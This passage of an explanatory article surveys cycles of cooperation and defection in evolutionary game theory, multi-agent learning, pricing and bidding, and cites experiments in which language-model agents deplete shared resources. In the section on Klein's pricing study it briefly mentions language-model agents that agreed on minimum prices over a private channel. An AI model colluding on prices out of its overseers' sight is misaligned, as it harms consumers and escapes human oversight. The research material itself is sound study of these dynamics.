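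| a < 0, b < 0 | Defectors take over and the resource runs out |

When a > 0 and b < 0, each agent would gain from cooperating if the others did, but none gains by cooperating first. In this model, a depleted resource therefore recovers only if a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors around it.

### What later models change

Weitz and colleagues proved that, in the original model, how fast the resource changes relative to the agents' behaviour does not affect whether the swings grow or shrink. They illustrated this with relative speeds (ε) from 0.1 to 10. The result depends on the resource changing only through the agents' actions.

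Tilman and colleagues let the resource also change by itself, as when fish breed or a pollutant decays. The resource level n then moves towards a value set by the current mix of behaviours, and some of a renewable stock remains even if everyone defects. In the pollutant version, the second equation becomes dn/dt = k(x − n), where k is the speed of adjustment. With the rich-state payoffs used here, lasting cycles still require a > 2b, but the resource must also change slowly enough. At a = 3 and b = 1, the balance point moves to x = n ≈ 0.58 and is unstable only if k is below about 0.065. Below that speed, the population can settle into a true limit cycle. A faster resource responds to each change in behaviour before the change has gone far, which removes the delay that drives the cycle.

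Small changes in how agents adopt strategies can have the same effect. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lets agents occasionally switch strategy at random. For suitable payoffs and switching rates, this turned the outward spiral into a stable limit cycle, which stayed clear of full depletion if random switching was not too rare. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (Liu, Cao and Wu, 2022) changes how strongly agents respond to payoff differences. With a = 3.5 and b = 1.5, the replicator equation produces an oscillating tragedy. If the chance of copying another agent instead follows an S-shaped logistic curve, where very large payoff differences add little, the paper's condition gives a stable limit cycle at the same payoffs. In a fixed environment with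 two strategies, the choice of curve would affect only how fast the mix of strategies changes.

Chance makes collapse more likely. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) simulated 10,000 individuals with payoffs for which the equations predict closed loops. Chance made the swings vary in size from one cycle to the next, and some runs drifted to an edge of the state space and stayed there. Groups of AI agents are often much smaller than 10,000, so chance could end their cycles sooner, unless individual agents sometimes try cooperating again unprompted.

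Lin and Weitz also put the individuals on a 100-by-100 grid where they met only their neighbours. The resource could then survive in some cases with a > 0 and b < 0, which always end in collapse in a well-mixed population. Cooperators formed clusters, so they met one another more often. When the resource stayed in place, cooperators spread outward in a wave and left rich patches behind for defectors to invade. When it mixed instantly across the whole grid, a single cluster of cooperators grew and shrank in ever larger swings until it died out. Lin and Weitz saw persistent oscillating tragedies only with instant mixing, but *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports them with local resources too. A single server queue is closer to instant mixing, since every request competes for the same capacity.

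In all of these models, agents cooperate or defect regardless of what a particular partner did before. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead describe each player by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Both probabilities evolve along with a renewable resource. For some payoffs all three oscillate stably, so the players' rule for responding to a partner cycles along with the frequency of cooperation.

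### Stochastic games and the value of looking ahead

If defection has the higher payoff in both the rich and the depleted state, the Weitz model leads to collapse. Cooperation can survive even then in stochastic games, where the players' moves determine which game they play next, as in the two prisoner's dilemmas that Hilbe and colleagues linked.

The reason is clearest for two players who both follow win-stay lose-shift. Let cooperation cost c and give the partner b₁ in the richer game and b₂ in the poorer one. Suppose that the players are cooperating in the richer game and that A defects once:

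- In that round, A saves the cost c.
- In the next round both defect, because their last moves differed. A misses out on b₁ − c.
- In the round after that both cooperate again, but their mutual defection has put them in the poorer game. A loses a further b₁ − b₂.
- Then they return to the richer game.

A gains nothing by defecting if these two losses add up to at least c, that is, if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. With the values in the experiment, b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, A gains 1 and loses 1.8. If the players always stayed in the richer game, A would lose only 1 and break even. If they always stayed in the poorer game, A would lose only 0.2 and come out ahead.

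A shared resource sustains more cooperation when defection degrades it sooner. Hilbe and colleagues simulated four players who moved between five versions of a public goods game. Cooperation reached 90% when a single defection took the group straight to the worst version, 77% when the value of the game fell gradually with the number of defectors, and 68% when it fell only after most players had defected. When the value never fell, cooperation was 15%. They also modelled a timeout, a period after a defection in which nobody could earn anything. Under that rule, even unconditional cooperation could be stable, which it never is in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

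These results concern players who consider past moves and whose success depends on the whole sequence of rounds. Agents that respond only to the current payoff would still defect.

### Do groups of language-model agents cycle?

GovSim, the 2024 test with the fishing lake, is the usual reference point for experiments with language models. Its agents took their catch, talked to one another and reflected on the result, but most groups failed to preserve the resource. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a given amount improved the results. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, point out that this prompt, like the rest of the test, relied on agents knowing how their actions led to payoffs.

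Agents sharing a commons had to learn from experience. Each chose how much effort to put into harvesting, could pay to punish another agent, saw how some of its peers had fared, and proposed and voted on a group rule. The researchers varied whether the resource started rich or scarce and whether the agents started out altruistic or selfish. Punishment and learning from successful peers could produce cooperation with several models, though some sustained it better than others. In a check with simple rule-based agents, cooperation faded after the researchers turned punishment off in round 15.

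This experiment can't show whether cooperation would have returned after a collapse, because it measured success by the number of rounds before the first collapse, a metric taken from GovSim. A group that recovered later would score the same as one that never did.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tracked a shared energy reserve over 24 rounds. Four copies of one model played households that had solar power and shared the reserve. Each household needed 10 kWh a night and had 7.25 kWh of surplus from the day, so together they were 11 kWh short. They could draw on the reserve, contribute surplus to it, store surplus privately or switch off some of their demand. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could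 not communicate, see what the others had drawn or know when the run would end.

The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started at 30 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. The main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. Each model had ten runs per condition.

| Shortage ÷ peak replenishment | Peak replenishment per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
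|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the scarcest condition, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model, and it never recovered before those runs ended. If they had drawn the missing 11 kWh every night, the reserve would have run out in round 10, ignoring battery wear, so they seem to have given up something, though not enough. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

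Even selfish agents could have avoided the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how households would act if each cared only about its own service and gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before. These households kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. When the weight was 90%, they drained it in the scarcest condition, with a gap of 0.582, close to Grok's. The language models behaved as if they gave little weight to later rounds, but the comparison cannot show whether they were impatient, planned poorly, or did not understand how the reserve refilled.

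So these groups collapsed, and there is no sign of a cycle. The Weitz model assumes that cooperating benefits the individual once the resource is depleted, and this is the main assumption that fails here. Under the benchmark's scoring, an agent loses 1 point for each kilowatt-hour of grid power it uses and half a point for each kilowatt-hour of demand it switches off. An agent that keeps a kilowatt-hour of its surplus for the night can save 1 point. If it puts that energy into an empty reserve and all four agents request equal amounts, it gets back at most a quarter of it. A lone contributor is worse off in that round, so b is negative. Switching off demand becomes worthwhile when the reserve is empty, since the agent loses half a point instead of one, but by then it leaves no energy in the reserve to regrow.

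The model also assumes that the resource can recover from near-depletion. In its equations, n can come very close to 0 but never reaches it, so cooperators can always restore the resource. The energy reserve, however, reached exactly zero in 28 of the 30 runs, and at zero it stops replenishing naturally.

The set-up also offered little of the protection found in stochastic games, because agents that could not see one another's draws and had no record of earlier rounds could not follow a rule like win-stay lose-shift. The penalty for overuse came late. If the households had drawn 11 kWh each night in the scarcest condition, replenishment would have fallen only from 9.17 to 9.03 kWh after two nights, but to about 4.4 kWh by the ninth round.

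A fair test for cycling would change both of the failed assumptions. The experimenters could add a small inflow that continues when the reserve is empty, and reward agents for contributing when it is low, by enough that a lone contributor is better off contributing. Runs would also need to be long enough for several cycles. If the agents then followed current payoffs, contributions should rise first and the reserve after them, and a plot of one against the other should trace loops in a consistent direction. The reward should not be too large, because in the Weitz model a large enough reward for the first agent to contribute makes the swings die out.

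## Cycles that arise from imitation and learning

Strategies can also replace one another in a cycle when there is no shared resource and the payoffs never change. How well a strategy does depends on which others are present, and that mix changes as strategies spread. The smallest such cycle has three strategies.

### The loop of three strategies

Suppose agents meet in pairs and play the queue game for ten rounds, each following one of three rules: always defect, tit for tat, or always cooperate. The table gives the total that an agent using the rule on the left earns against each opponent.

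| | Always defect | Tit for tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| **Tit for tat** | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The totals for the first two rules match those of the earlier repeated game with p = 0.9, so tit for tat again spreads among defectors only once its share exceeds 1/17. Below that share, it can grow only by chance. If agents don't play against themselves, tit for tat needs eight players in a population of 100 to spread without relying on chance, but only two in a group of 12. For a related version of the game, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a probability of 0.013 that a single tit-for-tat player eventually takes over a population of 100, compared with 0.01 for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

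Once the defectors are gone, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 30 against everyone, so the share of unconditional cooperators drifts up and down at random. Small complications push it upwards. If agents sometimes defect by mistake, two tit-for-tat agents fall into long exchanges of retaliation, which unconditional cooperators avoid. If keeping track of the other agent's moves lowers an agent's payoff at all, unconditional cooperators avoid that loss too.

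Let z be the share of unconditional cooperators in a population that otherwise plays tit for tat. A rare defector earns 50z + 14(1 − z), and everyone else earns 30. The defector earns more than the others when z is above 4/9.

Whether defectors then take over depends on how far the drift has gone. Let u be the number of tit-for-tat players for each unconditional cooperator, and v the number of defectors for each unconditional cooperator. Dividing one replicator equation by another removes time and leaves an equation with an exact solution:

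v = 16u − 2 + K·u^(10/9)

The constant K depends on the starting point. As long as there are any defectors, u rises, because tit for tat loses less to them than unconditional cooperation does. If unconditional cooperators made up more than 8/9 of the population when the first defectors arrived, K is positive, v grows without limit, and the population returns to constant defection. If their share was between 4/9 and 8/9, K is negative and v rises only for a time. For example, if the population starts with 70% unconditional cooperators and 30% tit for tat, defectors grow to about 51% of the population, run short of agents to exploit, and die out. About 89% of the remaining population then plays tit for tat, and the drift can begin again.

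There are therefore two loops, a short one in which an outbreak of defection restores the retaliators and a long one that passes through complete defection. In an infinite population without new arrivals, the long loop stops at complete defection, since a strategy that has died out does not return. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations in which agents occasionally switched to a random strategy. The population went from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Constant defection is the only one of the three strategies that does strictly better against itself than either alternative does against it, so the population would normally be expected to end there. But in some conditions it spent nearly all its time at tit for tat, so its long-run average would look like that of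 a settled population of retaliators even though it was still cycling.

### Why no strategy is safe for good

Cycling continues even when agents have more strategies to choose from. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that if the game is likely to go on long enough and agents may use any rule, a population can leave every Nash equilibrium, usually in two steps. First, a neutral mutant, which does exactly as well as the incumbents, becomes more common by chance. Its presence then lets in a third strategy that could not have spread alone, just as the unconditional cooperators let in the defectors.

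The same thing can happen to defection. "Suspicious" tit for tat defects in the first round and copies the opponent after that. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same 10 points as they do and can spread by random drift. When an ordinary tit-for-tat player meets a suspicious one, they take turns exploiting each other and each earns 25 points over ten rounds. Once suspicious players exceed 1/16 of the population, a lone tit-for-tat player therefore outperforms the defectors, even without a cluster of its own kind.

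Win-stay lose-shift has a similar weakness. Against a constant defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a total of 30 points over ten rounds. The cooperators earn the same total from one another. With these payoffs, even a few unconditional cooperators would give the defector an advantage.

Because the theory puts no limit on how sophisticated strategies can be, García and van Veelen infer that better reasoning may do little to prevent cycles. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on how agents explore new strategies, since this determines which mutants appear and how often. However, a population may take a very long time to find a path out of an equilibrium. In Axelrod's 1987 evolutionary simulations, cooperation collapsed and returned within 150 generations, in populations of 20. Other early simulations ran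 for only a few hundred generations. García and van Veelen note that cooperation emerged in one of these, but that the simulation was too short to show whether it would collapse. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations.

### Cycles from small samples

So far agents have changed only by being replaced. Two agents that stay in the game and learn can go round the same loop. In Galla (2011), *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, two players choose among the same three strategies, with nearly the same payoffs and a small cost for using tit for tat. Each player keeps a score A for every strategy. After observing N of the opponent's choices, it updates each score:

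new A = (1 − λ) × old A + average payoff the strategy would have earned against those N choices

The player then picks each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. The constant λ is the rate of forgetting. At λ = 0.01, an observation loses half its weight after about 69 updates.

With very large samples and little forgetting, the players settle near constant defection. More forgetting creates a second possible outcome in which all three strategies stay in use, and the players may cycle around it or spiral into it, depending on how much they forget. When this outcome is close to a mixture of tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, moderate forgetting increases cooperation. With complete forgetting, the players choose almost at random when β is low.

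Small samples keep the cycles going. Galla chose settings at which players with perfect information would spiral inwards to a resting point. Players who made only ten observations per update never settled. Each sample differed slightly from the opponent's actual habits, and this error pushed the players away from the resting point. They then circled back towards it until the next error pushed them away. The size of the swings is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations per update, so players must observe four times as many choices to halve the swings. An observer could easily blame these swings on a changing environment, although the only noise comes from the players' own sampling.

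### Learners that chase one another

In some games, cycles need neither noise nor new strategies. Suppose a monitoring program can inspect one of two queues at a time, and an agent floods one of them. The monitor gains a point if it inspects the flooded queue and loses a point otherwise, and the agent's payoff is the reverse. Game theorists call this matching pennies. Let x be the probability that the monitor inspects the first queue and y the probability that the agent floods it. If both adjust by the replicator equation,

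dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with x = y = 1/2. They never reach it from any other starting point because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. Its logarithm changes at the rate 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + 2(1 − 2y)(1 − 2x), which is zero.

Say the monitor starts by inspecting the first queue 90% of the time, while the agent floods both queues equally often. The agent shifts toward the second queue, and the monitor follows. By the time the monitor splits its inspections evenly, the agent floods the first queue only 10% of the time. When the monitor is down to 10% on the first queue, the agent is back at 50% and still shifting toward the first queue, and the monitor then follows the agent back. Over a full cycle, each averages 50% on the first queue.

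Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved their recurrence theorem for a family of rules that includes this one. Each learner favours the actions that would have earned the most so far, but a penalty keeps it from committing completely to one of them. The theorem covers zero-sum games, and networks of them, that have an equilibrium in which every action has some chance of being played. The proof shows that a quantity like the product above stays constant, which keeps the learners from drifting to the edge. It also shows that a set of starting points, measured by the learners' accumulated payoffs, never shrinks in volume during play, so the paths from those points can't all converge on one point. In a zero-sum game without such an equilibrium, some actions die out and the motion continues among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomizing.

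Regret, the usual performance measure for learning algorithms, does not show whether play cycles or converges. It is the gap between what a learner earned on average and what it would have earned from the best single action in hindsight. In the theorem's setting, every learner's regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/t while play keeps circling. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and chaotic learners can all have equally low regret.

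The theorem also assumes that learners adjust continuously, whereas software adjusts in steps. Each straight step along a curved path lands slightly outside it, so the loops traced by the monitor and the agent slowly widen. The motion can become chaotic when each learner has three actions to choose from. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed this for rock-paper-scissors in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (2002). Some starting points led to regular loops and others to paths that no one could predict far ahead.

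### Learners in a social dilemma

The recurrence theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. Two learners that choose only how often to cooperate in a one-shot game both settle on defection, so their strategies do not cycle.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same with Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the best one. Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect. When agents could instead choose partners after seeing everyone's last move, they all defected at first. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to pick cooperators and exploit them, and from about 5,000 they began to retaliate against exploiters. By about 15,000 most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, with tit for tat as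 the main strategy. The agents moved from defection to cooperation only once and did not return to defection.

Differences in how fast agents learn can also lead them to cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes each agent by two probabilities: p, of cooperating after the other agent cooperated, and q, of cooperating after it defected. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly an agent reciprocates. If an agent cooperates in one more round out of every hundred, its partner cooperates in r more on average, so the agent gives up c and gets back b·r. Cooperating more therefore benefits an agent only if its partner's r is above c/b.

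In the main simulation, 2,500 agents started with random strategies in a game where c/b was 1/2. At every step, each agent played all the others and moved its p and q, by an amount equal to its learning rate, in the direction that most increased its own payoff. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit for tat, which almost always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs in that case were close to the best the group could achieve.

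Both populations began by becoming unforgiving. Random strategies reciprocate too little to make cooperation worthwhile, so q fell to its minimum for every agent and p fell for many. But in the population with varied learning rates, slow learners that had started with a high p still had one when q reached its minimum. Cooperating with them was worthwhile, so the others learned to do it. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by swapping the two populations' learning rates when q reached its minimum. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached cooperation with a low uniform rate, and the other still ended in defection with varied rates, so the outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived the first phase.

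Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with equal rates cannot return to generous tit for tat after a disturbance that makes its agents less reciprocal. In 500 simulated disturbances of random size and direction, no population with equal rates recovered, while every population with varied rates did, after swings that gradually died away. Imhof and Nowak had earlier studied the same strategies with imitation and mutation instead of this kind of learning, and found cycles that continued indefinitely.

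In a large population, small random errors in learning had a similar effect to varied rates, but a pair of agents with such errors still ended up defecting. Even with varied rates, results were mixed in groups of ten, which is closer to the size of many AI teams. If the result carries over to deployed software, many copies of one learning program with identical settings would be the worst case for recovery.

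### Prices and bids

These dynamics would matter most in markets where software sets prices or bids, and economists described the pattern before such software existed. In the second part of *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly* (1988), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed two sellers of the same product who take turns setting a price. Suppose the product costs $1 to supply, 100 customers buy from whoever is cheaper, and nobody pays more than $2. If the rival charges $2.00, matching it earns $50 from half the customers, while undercutting it at $1.90 earns $90 from all of them. So the sellers undercut each other in steps of ten cents. Once the price reaches $1.10, matching it earns only $5 and undercutting it earns nothing, so a seller does better by returning to $2.00. It sells nothing that turn, but its rival will probably move to $1.90, and it can then earn $80 by selling to everyone at $1.80.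 Each seller would rather the other raised its price first, so the price may stay low for some time.

Maskin and Tirole proved that such cycles, called Edgeworth cycles, can be an equilibrium between sellers who plan ahead, as can a constant high price. Neither seller has to make a mistake, learn anything or change its strategy, because "undercut until the margin is too thin, then reset" is a single strategy that makes prices cycle.

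In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Timo Klein let Q-learning programs play a similar game. With only a few prices to choose from, the programs often settled on a constant price above the competitive level. As the number of prices grew, they more often ended up in cycles of undercutting each other and then resetting their prices, with an average price still above the competitive level. Nobody had programmed them to do either. They also could not communicate, unlike the language-model agents that agreed on minimum prices over a private channel.

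Klein's programs ran in a simulation. The best evidence of such cycles in real markets comes from petrol stations. Michael Noel (2007) found that prices at Toronto stations rose sharply and almost together, then fell in small steps until the next rise. These prices date from 2001, well before learning software could have caused the pattern, so it is harder to blame on software when it appears today.

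Automated bidding produced cycles in a real advertising market. The search company Overture auctioned its top positions to advertisers, who paid what they bid for each click and could change their bids at any time. Suppose the top position brings 200 clicks an hour and the second brings 100, a click is worth $4 to each of two advertisers, and the lowest allowed bid is $1. The second position at $1 earns $300 an hour. The top position at a bid of b earns 200 × (4 − b), which is more than $300 if b is below $2.50. The advertisers therefore outbid each other a cent at a time up to $2.50, then one drops back to $1 and the other follows to $1.01. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2007), by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, reports this sawtooth pattern in Overture's records from 2002 and 2003. Search engines later began charging the winner roughly the next bid down,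 which removes the reason to lower a winning bid.

Today's auto-bidders adjust bids to meet an advertiser's target for return on spending. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) showed in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* that when auto-bidders compete, their bids may have two possible resting points or oscillate without end, depending on who competes with whom. The result comes from mathematical models and simulations, and it does not establish how often live auctions behave this way.

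### How far this applies to agents with fixed weights

A language model with fixed weights does not follow a payoff gradient while it is in use, so the recurrence theorem and the learning-rate result apply to agents still in training, or to pricing software that keeps learning. The loop of three strategies applies more easily to fixed-weight models, because it requires only that users copy successful set-ups and that new set-ups keep appearing.

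Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 each in an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral style, and translate them into code. Groups of 12 agents then evolved by repeated copying, with higher earners more likely to be copied, until one style took over. When groups started with equal numbers of each style and there were no errors, the cooperative style won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive style won 2% of the runs, and its cooperative and neutral styles won 49% each.

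Neutral drift would produce that even split. Cooperative and neutral agents earned almost the maximum from each other, so mostly luck decided which style won. The next step of the loop could not follow, however, because agents drew a new strategy from the same 25 for every match, so a style could not gradually become less retaliatory. Each run also ended once one style had taken over, so no defectors could enter afterwards. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, the aggressive style won more often in all 12 combinations, and its win rate with Claude rose to 24%.

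In larger groups, copying led to defection. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and instruct it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The agents played three group games, including one with a shared resource. Each agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so it could not single out defectors for retaliation. In groups of 64, the population converged on mostly selfish agents with low total payoffs and did not return to cooperation.

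Population size can also change which model wins. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to collect 120 units, or risk losing what they had kept. Group members share the same outcome, so whoever contributes less always earns more, unless the loss is certain and the group fails. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a 90% risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between games, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed an equal share in every round, won at moderate and high risk. The winner changed when the population reached only seven or eight agents.

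Huynh and colleagues allowed for new arrivals, assuming that each newcomer either takes over the population or disappears before the next one comes. They then calculated the average share of time that each model would dominate in the long run. A population that always passes through the models in the same order can have the same shares as one that moves back and forth between them, so these averages can't show whether the population cycles.

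Agents with fixed weights can also write down their strategies and revise them, which brings them closer to the learners in Galla's model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents running Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. Between ten-round matches, each agent could read the other's program and rewrite its own. Only 9.9% of the rewritten programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In many of the rewrites, the agent tried to exploit a weakness in that program or defend against an attack, as a learner in matching pennies would.

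In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the programs became simpler over ten matches, as agents stopped analysing the opponent's code and relied on variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs of agents told to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximize their score. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the score-maximizers always took over. Neither set of payoffs had the circular pattern needed for sustained cycling. But those payoffs were fixed averages for three kinds of instruction, so the calculation could not include agents that stop retaliating once nobody around them defects. The agents also rewrote their programs only nine times, which gave them little time to develop that behaviour.

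## Shocks, seasons and other outside changes

So far the payoffs have either stayed fixed or changed because of what the agents did to a shared resource. When a change comes from outside, as when demand rises every weekday morning or a network slows down, the agents can only react.

An agent fails to adapt to an outside change if it keeps its old strategy when another would now do better. It adapts harmfully if it changes its strategy and the group ends up worse off than if the agent had kept the old one. To tell these apart, an experimenter can rerun the changed conditions with the old strategy held fixed and compare the results.

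### When switching is the right response

In the queue game, holding back against an opponent that plays Grim does at least as well as flooding when the chance p of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs. If a single shock halves the server's capacity and all four payoffs with it, the threshold is still 1/2, so an agent that starts flooding because its payoffs have dropped is making a mistake. If the shock instead lowers only the reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 2, the threshold rises to 3/4. At p = 0.6, flooding then gives an agent a higher payoff for as long as the shock lasts. But an agent that floods during a short shock loses the cooperation that Grim would have kept up afterwards.

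Seasons repeat, so an agent can prepare for them. If flooding harms nobody at night, an agent that floods at night and holds back by day is following a single strategy that depends on the time. A learner that ignores the clock has to relearn the right action whenever the season changes. If the best action changes every 100 rounds and the learner needs 100 rounds to notice, it will be wrong almost all the time.

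Under slow drift, payoffs change too little in any one round to justify a switch. Suppose p = 0.6 and the temptation T starts at 5 and rises by 0.01 a day. Holding back stops being the better choice when T passes 6, after 100 days. An agent that switches on day 5 is probably reacting to noise, and one that still holds back on day 200 is getting a lower payoff than it could.

A change in communication can alter the incentives even if the payoff table stays the same. Suppose B needs k extra rounds to find out that A has started flooding. A then collects 5 points a round for k + 1 rounds before its payoff falls to 1, so A does at least as well by holding back only if p^(k+1) is at least 1/2. At p = 0.9, this condition holds for delays of up to five rounds.

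Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) proved that players who see each other's moves late can still sustain cooperation if they wait long enough before reacting. Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, derived a sufficient condition for cooperation when each player has an agent at every location of a network and news takes time to travel. The condition depends on the number of locations and the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two locations furthest apart.

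### Seasons with a fixed equilibrium

In the fixed game between the monitor and the flooding agent, each averages 50% on the first queue as they chase each other. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) studied games whose payoffs vary with the season but whose equilibrium does not, as in a market that grows and shrinks over the year without changing what each competitor should do. They proved that play is still recurrent and that, in two-player games, average payoffs converge to the average equilibrium value over a season. However, average strategies can fail to reach the equilibrium, even in matching pennies with stakes that rise and fall.

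Let x and y again be the monitor's and the agent's probabilities of choosing the first queue, and suppose each learner changes its probability at a speed proportional to what it would gain by doing so. The pair (x, y) moves in a circle around (1/2, 1/2), and tripling the stakes triples its speed. Now suppose the stakes are three times as high for a quarter of each period as for the rest, and the pair moves halfway round a circle of radius 0.4 in each season. If x is above 1/2 throughout the low-stakes season, it is above 1/2 for three quarters of the time. The average of x is then 1/2 + 0.4/π, or about 63%, although the equilibrium is 50% in both seasons.

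An observer might conclude that the monitor preferred the first queue. The observer could not detect this mistake from average payoffs, which are exactly zero, as they would be at the equilibrium.

Fiez and colleagues also showed that in some games, play does not keep returning to where it began if the payoffs are not periodic or the equilibrium moves.

### When learning keeps pace with the season

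Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025), in *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium*, examined games in which the equilibrium moves with the season. Their main example is matching pennies with a small change. For the monitor, catching a flood in the first queue is worth 1 + 0.1 cos ωt, and catching one in the second is worth 1 − 0.1 cos ωt, where ω sets how fast the season turns. The equilibrium moves only between 47.5% and 52.5%. Learning follows the equations

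dx/dt = 2(y − 1/2 + (1/40) cos ωt)

dy/dt = −2(x − 1/2 + (1/40) cos ωt)

Without the cosine terms, the learners would circle at a natural frequency of 2. If ω is also 2, each seasonal push comes at the same point of the circle and adds to the one before. Starting from (1/2, 1/2), the amplitude grows by about 0.11 per cycle, and in the fifth cycle the agent sends all its floods to one queue. If ω is 4/3, the pushes soon fall out of step with the circling and partly cancel, and both probabilities stay within 0.12 of 1/2.

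The proof of unlimited growth does not restrict probabilities to between 0 and 1. When Fujimoto and colleagues added those limits in simulations, the swings were still large near the matching speed, but the average strategies converged. If the season also changes how fast the learners circle, matching can occur when their average frequency is any whole multiple of the season's, although the effect was weak for multiples of three or more. Games with more than two actions can have several natural frequencies, each of which can match the season's.

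Faster learning is therefore not always safer. An operator who sees daily swings in prices or bids could try both a higher and a lower learning rate in a test copy of the system. If the swings shrink in both cases, synchronisation is a likely cause.

### What convergence requires

Some learning rules settle in a changing zero-sum game, but which ones do depends on the kind of change. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) compares two refinements of gradient learning in games with no limits on the strategies. An extra-gradient learner takes a trial step, checks the payoffs there, and uses them to choose its real step. An optimistic learner skips the trial step and assumes that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's.

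Extra-gradient and optimistic learners both converge in a fixed game. In a periodic game whose equilibrium stays the same, extra-gradient learners with small enough steps still converge, and exponentially fast, while optimistic learners can move away from the equilibrium exponentially fast. This is likely because optimistic learners use the last round to predict the next, which works poorly when the game has changed between rounds. After a shock, both converge if the disturbance fades faster than 1/t. Extra-gradient learners eventually converge even if it fades more slowly.

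For slow drift, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, proved a guarantee for optimistic learners whose strategies do have limits. Define a pair's gap in a round as the most that either player could gain by changing its strategy alone. Over T rounds, the average gap is at most a constant times

√((1 + V + W)/T)

Here V is the total distance the equilibrium moves, and W is the sum of the squared changes in the payoff table. A tiny change in payoffs can make an equilibrium jump, so V allows approximate equilibria, which can stay the same when the exact one jumps.

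The gap shrinks to zero if V and W both grow more slowly than T. For example, if the equilibrium moves by 1/t in round t, V grows like the logarithm of T. If it moves by 0.01 every round, V grows in proportion to T and the guaranteed gap never vanishes. When the drift is steady and V is the larger term, the drift must be about four times slower to halve the guaranteed gap.

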